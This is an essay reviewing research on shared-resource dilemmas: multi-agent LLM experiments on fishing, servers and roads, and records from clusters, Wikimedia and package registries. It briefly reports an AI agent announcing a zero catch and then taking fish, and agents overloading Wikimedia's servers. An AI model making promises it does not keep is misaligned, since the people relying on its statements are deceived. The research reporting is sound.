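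The rules leave room for conflict. An agent could put five workers on each routine check instead of one, which would finish the checks in roughly four hours but leave too few tokens for the planned jobs. It could also cancel everybody else's work. A selfish agent would have good reason to do either, and if all the agents raced, most of the budget could go on unfinished jobs. Yet the main failure that Paliskara and colleagues describe is inaction, and two of the four users had volunteered to give way. The information needed for a good plan was spread over four conversations, and no agent took charge of combining it.

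Advice from a lead or a list of priorities changed the agents' behavior, although neither remedy changes anyone's payoffs. Players who care only about their own jobs should not respond to such remedies, so this also suggests that the agents cared about more than their own jobs. The evidence is not conclusive, because their instructions also told them to follow the lead or the list, which partly replaced each user's goal with a common one.

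In a third test, agents edited a shared food order or travel booking, and some failures occurred because an agent ordered before receiving a message. One user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In nearly every completed order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

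### Agents that take too much

Agents do overuse resources in other experiments. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the lake starts full, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Fishing ends if fewer than 5 tons remain. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

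The best of fifteen models, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all twelve months in 53% of runs. Most of the others used it up within two months. Agents that empty the lake in the first month get 20 tons each, while restraint would have given them 120 tons each over the year. Piatti and colleagues attributed most failures to agents not working out the long-term effects of their catches, and found that talking reduced overuse by 21%. But agents don't have to do what they say they will. In a three-agent fishing game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a catch of zero and then took five fish, having calculated that the total would stay within the lake's nine-fish limit.

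Newer models do better, but not reliably. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, many of them small, on a version in which each agent needs seven units of fish per round to survive. With plenty of fish, the lake lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs. In 52.5% of runs, it lasted and no agent starved. That share rose to 75% when agents could write rules as short programs and vote on them, but the increase is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, it lasted in only 20–25% of runs, with or without rules.

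In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) used a game in which each round, taken alone, is a true prisoner's dilemma. Four agents share $120, and each may take up to $30. A dollar taken earns the taker a third of a point, and a dollar left earns every agent a quarter of a point. An agent therefore always scores higher in that round by taking more, but each agent gets only 10 points if all take the maximum, compared with 30 if none takes anything. The money left doubles before the next round, up to $120.

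Over twelve rounds, groups of GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o and two other models preserved the pool in all five of their runs. GPT-4o scored only 53% in GovSim, so part of the improvement probably comes from an easier game. Agents gain little by overusing the pool, and a cap on each agent limits the damage. When one agent could choose last and take everything left, GPT-5 groups lost the pool in every run, and only GPT-4o, of the six models in the main comparison, always kept it.

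In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) asked whether selfishness alone explains such losses. Four copies of a model shared an energy reserve, and each had to maintain its own electricity supply without communicating with the others. With all three models tested, the copies kept the reserve healthy when it could refill as fast as they needed. When they needed 20% more energy than the reserve could replace at its fastest, they drained it, although they could have switched off some equipment instead.

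The researchers compared this with the calculated behaviour of purely selfish users. Selfish users who valued the next round at 0.95 of the present one would have preserved the reserve for their own later use, while those who valued it at 0.90 would have drained it about as far as the agents did. The calculation considers only users who stick to fixed proportions, but it suggests that the agents could have avoided the loss without any concern for others if they had given more weight to their own future supply.

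### Spare capacity that agents leave idle

Agents can also underuse a shared resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A failed and then recovered, with room for six jobs a round, while server B always had room for two. A status report ran two rounds late, so it still listed A as down after it had recovered.

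The agents' first difficulty was discovering that A had recovered. In a controlled test with two models, agents whose instructions did not say that A might recover never tried it in 1,152 decisions. After a 69-word explanation, up to 99% of agents tried A, but almost none did when the status report had a more compact layout.

The second difficulty arose once agents knew where a job had succeeded. With nine jobs unfinished and one round left, the researchers showed every agent a true record of a job that had just succeeded on server A. The two servers, A and B, could finish eight jobs between them. Agents running four of the five models tested sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A, so about six jobs finished and B was almost idle. Agents running the fifth model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent about two thirds of their requests to B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9 jobs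 on average.

If all nine agents use A, each has a 6 in 9 chance of service, but any one of them could move to B and be certain of it, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. With seven at A and two at B, nobody gains by moving. The two at B are already certain of service, and an agent at A has a 6 in 7 chance, which would drop to 2 in 3 if it became the third at B. This arrangement also finishes eight jobs, the most possible, so the agents' interests do not conflict with the group's.

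Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's instructions, without saying what it was for. In some groups every agent saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The table gives the average number of jobs finished.

| Model | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
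| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol's choice depended on the number. In a separate test, it never chose B when the number was below 0.7 and chose B two thirds of the time when it was higher. When all nine agents saw the same high number, most of them chose B, and the group finished only two to four jobs. When the agents saw different numbers, some chose A and others chose B. Sol agents chose A almost equally often in both cases, 160 and 158 times out of 216, so the gain from different numbers came entirely from how the choices were divided within each group.

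Whether the remedy works depends on the model, since Haiku and Luna mostly ignored the number. But Haiku agents spread out when their instructions told those with numbers below 0.22 to use B and all others to use A. Haiku and Sol followed this rule exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. The average fell short of eight because some groups had more agents with numbers below 0.22 than others. A scheduler that assigned each job to a server could finish eight every time.

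### A warning that emptied a road

Agents may keep crowding together even after repeated losses. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads each day. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of drivers on that road. An even split, in which every trip takes 60 minutes, is both the social optimum and a Nash equilibrium.

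When the agents received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch. Trips rose to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents stayed on one road. With 47 agents on the crowded road and 3 on the other, an agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26. The pattern lasted for the full 100 rounds, even though the agents saw their own recent travel times. Almost no agents switched, but most of the reasons they gave for their choices mentioned other drivers switching.

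People in groups of 20 who were given the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so about half followed it on a typical day. Of 100 AI agents in groups of the same size, 98 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time.

In mixed groups, people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' trips averaged 80. There were too few people to fill the empty road, but they lowered the group's average to 71 minutes, compared with about 96 for agents alone. Anyone who had to bear an agent's delays would have done better to choose the road themselves.

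The effect varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also moved towards avoiding the tip, but the warning added only about 3 minutes to Haiku's trips and 5 to Gemini's. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, its average trip with the warning fell to 70–75 minutes. Agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road even without the warning when they used its default level of reasoning. The agents were always instructed to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another.

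### Why copies of one model miss an equilibrium

In the working equilibrium of the commons game, every user takes the same share, so identical agents could reach it by making identical choices. When agents choose between two servers or two roads, however, some must choose differently from others to spread the load. Copies of an agent that receive the same information choose each option with the same probability, so if that probability is close to 0 or 1, most of them end up on the same server or road.

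The agents could in principle randomise. In the test with nine jobs, one equilibrium has every agent choosing A with probability 0.81, and about 7.3 jobs finish. But nothing ensures that a model will choose A with that probability. With the compact status report, Luna chose A 74% of the time and finished 7.33 jobs. With the longer report, which gave the same capacities, it chose A 98% of the time and finished 6.17.

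Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, proved a limit on what randomising can achieve. If two copies choose among K targets independently and with the same probabilities, their chance of choosing different ones is at most 1 − 1/K. With eight targets, that is 7/8. To take all eight in four rounds, two at a time, they must avoid a clash every time, and the chance of that is at most

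7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.27.

Predicting the other agent's behaviour does not reliably prevent clashes, because two copies that both expect a clash may make the same move to avoid it. Labels can help if agents know how to use them. Yuan and colleagues labelled two copies of a Qwen model "Leader" and "Follower" and gave them ten rounds to take eight targets. With ordinary reasoning, the pair succeeded in 41% of trials. When the researchers told each agent to work out a division of labour from the labels and the task, and then take its own part, the pair succeeded in 99%.

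The same instructions helped in GovSim when agents could not talk, increasing the average time the resource lasted from about 3 of the 12 rounds to about 10. When the agents instead tried to predict one another's catches, the resource lasted only about 4 rounds, since an agent that expects others to take fish has a reason to take them first.

Differences in habit can have the same effect on people as private numbers had on Sol. Some human drivers consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, so they used both roads without agreeing on a plan. Giving agents different information can have a similar effect. In groups of 20 agents that all saw the previous day's travel times, trips took 71 minutes. When 5 of the 20 received the tip and warning instead, trips took 65 minutes, but when all 20 did, trips took 95 minutes.

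When agents all react the same way, demand can also swing back and forth, as it does in the commons game when everyone adjusts at once. In a trial with the two servers in which neither failed, 16 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 chose A, which served six. The ten it rejected all moved to B, which served two, and the remaining eight all returned to A. When the agents could not see the counts, most of those rejected tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

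### What the tasks leave out

The users in these experiments are mostly scripts. Unlike real users, they do not complain when another agent cancels their work, change their agent's instructions when jobs go badly overnight, or stop using the agent. The agents have no stake in a job either, except where their instructions tell them to care about it. An experiment can therefore show that a model follows a particular instruction badly in a group, but not how long a real team would tolerate the results.

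Researchers also choose tasks in which requests conflict so that they can see differences between arrangements. The gap in results between a team and a coordinator does not measure how often deployed agents face such conflicts. Operators may already prevent some of these conflicts with individual quotas, or by letting only a job's owner cancel it.

These percentages may change over time. On different dates in October 2026, Ezaki and colleagues gave Luna the same instructions and no record of success, and the share of requests it sent to A ranged from 27% to 52%. A provider can also change or replace a model at any time. Differences between arrangements tested together are more reliable, but a remedy that works for one model may fail for another.

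Finally, most of the groups are copies of a single model with nearly identical instructions. People who share a real server may use agents from several companies, with different instructions and memories of past work. These differences could spread out demand, as differences in people's habits do, but agents that all read the same status page might still react to it in the same way.

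## Records from clusters, public servers and paid services

Operators of real systems record who used a machine and when, but seldom what each job was worth to its user. Without those values, it is hard to tell a prisoner's dilemma from crowding that no agreement could improve. If Ruth and Omar both used their server heavily every day, the log would look the same whether they were in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would gain by cutting back, or had capacity to spare, so that both would lose by it.

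Records also don't show what would have happened if some users had taken less, so the best evidence comes from cases where an operator changed a rule or blocked a user and could see the result.

### Eight years on a university cluster

In *Is Sharing Caring?* (2023), Mehboob, Bashir and colleagues analysed the records of a University of Massachusetts cluster with about 14,300 cores, the parts of a processor that can each run a separate task. Between 2014 and 2021, 1,790 people submitted 67 million jobs, about 94% of which took four hours or less. Academic users tend to work towards deadlines, and jobs arrived in bursts. In about 90% of five-minute periods, no more than 30 jobs arrived, but sometimes more than 200 did.

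The number of people using the cluster each day rose from 2015 to the end of 2018, then fell steeply, and total computing time fell too. The drop roughly coincided with a change in the cluster's prices, which may have driven some people away. But there is no similar cluster with unchanged prices for comparison, and other changes in 2019 could also have caused the drop.

For the study's main result, Mehboob and colleagues simulated running the university's real jobs, mostly those of 2016, on rented cloud machines. In the simulation, the university could rent machines by the hour at the normal price or reserve them for a long period at 60% of that price.

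| Arrangement | Price per hour of use, compared with the normal price | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 125 reserved machines only | 60% | More than a week |
| 225 reserved machines only | Nearly 100% | 14 hours |
| 50 reserved machines, renting more at once when needed | 94% | None |
| Reserved machines, renting more when a job would wait over 24 hours | 77% | 13.5 hours |

A reserved machine costs the same whether or not anyone uses it. If it is busy all the time, each hour of use costs 60% of the normal price, but if it is busy half the time, each hour costs 120%. Users therefore save one another money by keeping the machines busy, but they also make one another wait when their work comes in bursts.

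Mehboob and colleagues then assumed that people would leave if their average wait was more than 15 times the average length of their jobs. Under the last arrangement in the table, over 80% would leave, and those who stayed would no longer save anything by sharing. Mehboob and colleagues write at one point that only 20% of users wait that long. This is probably a slip, because fewer than 30% of users remain in the simulation even when people tolerate much longer waits.

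No user in the records made this choice. Under the threshold, a user with the average wait of 13.5 hours would leave if their jobs averaged less than 54 minutes. But someone who submits work in the evening and reads the results the next day might be happy to stay. The simulation shows that sharing becomes poor value if users are that impatient, but it doesn't show how impatient real users are.

Even if the assumption is right, the departures are not a prisoner's dilemma, because the people who leave are assumed to prefer paying more to waiting. The departures hurt patient users, who would have accepted the wait for the 23% discount. These users resemble players in an assurance game, because staying is worthwhile for them only if enough others stay.

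How the operator divides the bill also affects who gains. If everyone pays the same hourly price, people with steady work help pay for the extra machines needed for other people's bursts of work. If people pay for the machines their own jobs use, about 22% of users, mostly large ones whose work comes in bursts, pay more than the average price.

Boston University's buy-in cluster, in which research groups own some of the machines, provides a simpler record of who benefits from sharing. Shi and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2015–2016 owners used 14.2 million processor-hours on their own machines, and other people used another 7.5 million while those machines were idle. Borrowers thus accounted for about a third of the use, with little disruption to the owners, whose jobs had priority. The figures do not show whether groups bought fewer machines because they could borrow.

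### Disguised jobs and idle loops

Ghodsi and colleagues, who proposed Dominant Resource Fairness, reported two cases of users getting around a cluster's rules. One cluster ran MapReduce, which processes data in a "map" phase and then a "reduce" phase. Each phase had its own quota. Map capacity was scarce, so some users disguised map work as reduce work.

The disguise helped those users and may have delayed people with genuine reduce work. But if the reduce capacity would otherwise have been idle, the trick used it without harming anyone. Finding out which happened would require a record of how busy both kinds of capacity were.

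In the other case, a search company gave users their own machines if they kept them busy enough, for example 80% of the time. Some users added loops that did no useful work. Someone with enough real work to fill 30% of a machine's time could fill another 50% with loops and keep the machine.

This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because the loops waste capacity that others could use. If everyone adds them, people hold on to machines they barely need and have nowhere to run extra work when they are busy. Whether they would all prefer to share depends on how often they need more than one machine. Ghodsi and colleagues also describe this only briefly, and don't say how many users were involved or how much work they displaced.

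A padded time request is harder to interpret than a loop that does nothing. The Massachusetts records include each job's requested time limit and actual running time, so researchers could use them to measure how much users overstate. But many schedulers stop a job when it reaches its limit, which gives honest users a reason to request too much time, so a large gap between the two times would not show that anyone was trying to gain an advantage.

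### Crawlers and readers on Wikimedia's servers

Public websites serve anyone who sends a request, including crawlers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, had grown by 50% since January 2024. Most of the growth came from programs collecting openly licensed images for AI models.

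Crawlers cost more to serve than readers do. Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres around the world, so most readers of a popular article get it from a nearby copy. Crawlers also request pages that few people read, which have to come from a main data centre. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. By these figures, a bot's page view produced on average over three times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

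Readers noticed the loss of spare capacity in December 2024, when former US president Jimmy Carter died. His English Wikipedia page received more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many people also played a 90-minute video of a 1980 presidential debate, and total network traffic doubled. Some of Wikimedia's connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users.

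Crawlers could contribute to such a slowdown without causing the surge. Suppose a link normally runs at 40% of capacity, and a major event adds another 40 percentage points, bringing it to 80%. If crawlers raise the normal load by half, to 60%, the same event fills the link.

Mueller and colleagues, engineers who know the system, believed that Wikimedia's network should have coped with the surge, which implies that readers would have had no trouble without the crawlers. But they did not publish the figures for each network link that would confirm this.

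Crawler operators have reasons to take more than a website's operators would like. Wikimedia's April 2025 rules required them to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. Wikimedia's media library, Commons, then held 144 million files. Even if the files averaged only 2 megabytes, a crawler that obeyed the rule would need almost three years to copy them all.

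A Wikipedia editor who replied to the report pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no bulk download of those files for over a decade. Mueller answered that crawlers also scraped material available in bulk, probably because their operators preferred one tool that worked on every website. A bulk download might therefore reduce the load without removing it.

Some of the copying benefits nobody. Petrillo and Müller reported in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that several teams in one large company may collect the same data without knowing about one another. The company could get the same data with less work by coordinating its teams, so the waste comes from poor organisation inside the company, not from a conflict between companies. Other operators deliberately ignored Wikimedia's instructions to crawlers or evaded its limits on request rates.

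Smaller sites have less capacity to absorb the load. SemLab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* describes a research database on a server with two processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. By the end of September 2025, the server was receiving about a million requests a day, or nearly 12 a second. It slowed down and sometimes needed restarting. Crawlers that followed every link collected many old versions of the same entries, which were probably of little use to their operators.

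### An outage with one main cause

Wikimedia also runs a service that answers queries using Wikidata, its free database of facts. A single query can take a lot of computing, so a few users can overload the service. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill, and Wikipedia's Donors Are Paying* (2026) summarises Wikimedia's account of an outage that lasted nearly four days in May 2026. At its worst, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers gave answers from data more than 20 hours old.

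Engineers first set limits using a sample of one request in 128, but the sample missed the program causing much of the trouble. They found it on the last day by reading the logs. Such a sample measures the number of requests rather than the work they require, so a program that sends relatively few but very demanding queries can be hard to detect.

Time-outs returned to their normal rate once engineers blocked the program, according to a follow-up note on Wikimedia Phabricator (2026), the foundation's bug tracker, that appears to describe the same outage. This is stronger evidence of cause than most usage records provide, because the engineers removed one user and the harm stopped. It also suggests that the outage was not a prisoner's dilemma among many users, since one heavy user caused it and the others could not have prevented it by modestly reducing their own use.

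In October 2026, Wikimedia said that AI agents operated by OpenAI had sent its servers millions of requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata service. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that Wikimedia thinks this traffic may have contributed to the May outage. Wikimedia has not identified the agents as the program its engineers blocked. The service was also fragile because it relied on database software that the software's developers had abandoned in 2018.

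Engineers cannot always tell what caused an overload. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) describes two periods of delay in one day, the longer lasting over two hours. Engineers using their normal tools saw no plainly abusive traffic. Many users with reasonable requests may have arrived at once, or a heavy user may have escaped notice, as one program did in May 2026.

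Wikidata also asks programs that edit it to pause when the query service falls too far behind. As Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* explains, this slows down only the programs that obey the signal. In spring 2026, one user reported that for several days the delay was so long that requests from programs obeying the signal always failed. A program that ignored the signal could have kept working, so those that obeyed it were at a disadvantage, like a network sender that slows down when others don't. The record does not show how many programs ignored the signal or how much of the delay they caused.

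### Limits that also block careful users

In March 2026, Wikimedia began limiting how many requests a program could make across all its projects. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) announced low limits for anonymous requests and higher ones for programs that identify themselves. Well-known users and community-approved bots were exempt. About a third of requests came from unidentified sources, which made it hard to favour readers and volunteers over commercial crawlers.

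The limits improved the incentives, because a program that identified itself honestly could now do more than an anonymous one. But they also created work for small users. In a discussion on Wikitech-l (2026), Wikimedia's technical mailing list, a volunteer worried that people would drop small projects if they had to negotiate for access. A Wikimedia representative answered that the exemptions and the higher limits would be enough in most cases.

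Magdinier (2026), in *Wikidata rate limiting and reconciliation service*, reported errors and incomplete results among users of OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. In a 2024 survey, 44% of OpenRefine users said they used Wikidata to match names in their tables to known people, places and things. The errors appeared at about the same time as Wikidata's new rate limits, but the timing alone does not show how many the limits caused.

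Earlier measures had also blocked careful users. In January 2026, engineers trying to restore the query service blocked someone whose program sent two requests an hour, according to Novaknown. Geneea, a company that maintains its own copy of Wikidata, wrote in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikidata updater from wikidata-query-rdf is blocked* that it had been blocked even though it identified its program as the rules required. It had started from a bulk download and fetched only updates, as Wikimedia encourages heavy users to do.

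Crawler operators are in a prisoner's dilemma only if they themselves lose when all of them crawl fast. Geneea and the users whose queries timed out lost from heavy automated use. But a company that only wants one copy of each page can try again after an outage, so it may lose very little.

The harm from most crawling falls mainly on people who don't run the crawlers, such as readers, donors and the staff who keep the servers running. An agreement among crawler operators to slow down would help those people but might leave the operators worse off, so the problem is one of externalities rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Operators that depend on fresh answers, such as companies that run AI assistants, have more to lose from outages and may be in a prisoner's dilemma. Wikimedia's figures do not separate the two groups or show how much either would pay for a faster service.

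Companies that reuse Wikipedia's articles could also gradually reduce its supply of volunteers, because Wikipedia recruits them from its visitors and people who read the articles elsewhere may never visit the site. If volunteers become scarce, every company that relies on the articles will have less new material. Each company would bear only part of that loss, which could create a dilemma over whether to credit Wikipedia and send readers back to it. Measurements of server load cannot test this, because the harm would come from a shortage of volunteers.

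Heavy load has also had one benefit. The collections platform museum-digital (2025) described crawlers as a free stress test because they find a site's slowest pages and can bring the site down by overusing them. Its developers then have to make those pages more efficient, which also helps ordinary visitors, although the developers did not choose the timing and they bear the cost.

### Who pays for package registries

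Programmers build software with shared components that they download from public package registries. In September 2025, eight organisations, including the Python Software Foundation and the Rust Foundation, published a joint statement about the cost of running these registries. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025) gives the text, which states that a small number of organisations pay for most of the infrastructure, while most large commercial users pay nothing.

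Many companies use automated systems to rebuild and test their software, and these download the same components each time instead of keeping a copy. According to the statement, these systems cause much of the strain, and AI is adding to it. Some companies also use the registries free of charge to distribute their own commercial products.

OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) forecasts more than 10 trillion downloads from the registries in 2026, or over a billion an hour. The OpenJS Foundation puts the 2025 total at close to 10 trillion. Both figures are too heavily rounded to show how fast use is growing.

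A single download costs almost nothing. OpenSSF puts the registries' costs at millions of dollars a year. If the total were $10 million, a million downloads would cost about $1 on average. A company that eliminated a million unnecessary downloads would save the registries very little, and might spend more than that on its engineers' time. Overuse may still cause problems at busy times, which the average doesn't reflect.

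Much of the registries' work also has little to do with the number of downloads. Staff and volunteers check new packages, remove malicious ones and help people who lose access to their accounts. Python's registry was gaining nearly 900 packages a day in 2026. The main problem is therefore closer to Gnutella's, where too few people contributed files, than to an overloaded server. Every company benefits from a reliable registry, but each may prefer that others pay for it.

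This could be a prisoner's dilemma if no company gains enough from its own contribution to justify the cost, while all would gain if all contributed. But some companies pay for whole registries, as GitHub does for npm, Microsoft for NuGet and Sonatype for Maven Central. They may benefit enough to pay regardless of what others do, in which case they are not in a dilemma, even though many other companies use their registries for free. The signatories described the situation as "not (yet) a crisis", and their figures do not show that companies which download for free have suffered as a result.

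Limits can reduce waste when users lose little by cutting back. In a comment published by LWN (2025), a Linux news site, a reader said their team had been downloading wastefully from Docker Hub, which distributes ready-to-run software. The team fixed the problem as soon as Docker Hub's new limits caused a build to fail. This is only one person's account, but the overuse it describes gave the team almost no benefit and had continued because they had no reason to notice it.

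### Metered prices and flat fees

Paid services can charge for each unit of use, so that whoever wastes computing time pays for it. In the price list that Mehboob and colleagues used, a 64-core machine from Amazon cost $2.46 an hour, or $1.55 an hour for a customer who reserved it for a year. Someone who left it running all weekend for no reason would pay for those hours, and other customers would lose nothing as long as the provider had machines to spare.

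Wikimedia now sells high-volume access too, and has signed agreements with companies including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. *Mining the commons* warns that these deals can look like a fair way to recover costs but also like enclosure, the historical fencing off of common land for private gain. Who controls a shared resource is a separate issue from congestion, since a paid channel could relieve the public servers and still give large companies better access than everyone else.

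By contrast, a subscriber on a flat fee pays nothing for an extra hour of use. In July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for paying users of its AI model Claude, in addition to limits that reset every five hours. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Some people had been running its programming tool, Claude Code, day and night, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan.

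A flat fee would create a true prisoner's dilemma if subscribers had to cover the whole cost between them. Suppose 100 people split the bill equally, and each can run an extra overnight task that adds $10 to the bill and is worth $4 to the person running it. Running the task raises that person's share by only 10 cents, so they gain $3.90 whatever the others do. If all 100 run the task, each pays $10 for something worth $4 and loses $6.

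Anthropic set the fee in advance, so its subscribers did not split the bill in this way, and the first loss from heavy use fell on the company. Other subscribers would lose if heavy use slowed the service or led the company to raise fees or tighten limits for everyone. The figure of tens of thousands of dollars does not measure either effect. It values usage at the company's prices, which may be well above what the usage cost to provide.

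The weekly limits reduced what the heaviest users could do. Whether other subscribers gained could be tested by comparing delays and refused requests before and after the change, with similar demand and the same number of machines. A weekly limit also gives people a new reason to use more if unused allowance expires, because a subscriber with plenty left on the last day loses nothing by using it on work that hardly matters.
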